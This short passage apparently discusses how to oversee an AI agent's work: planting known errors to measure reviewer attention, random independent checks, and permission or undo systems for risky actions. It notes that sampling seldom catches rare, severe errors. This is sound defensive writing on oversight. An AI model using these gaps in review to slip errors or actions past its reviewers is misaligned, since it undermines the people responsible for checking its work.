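A company can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many they catch. Seeing errors more often may also help reviewers stay alert. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, which become harder to imitate as the obvious mistakes disappear. A second reviewer who independently checks a random sample can find errors that nobody thought to plant, but will seldom see the rarest and most severe ones. For actions that could do serious damage, a permission system or a reliable way to undo them is safer than depending on a reviewer's attention.
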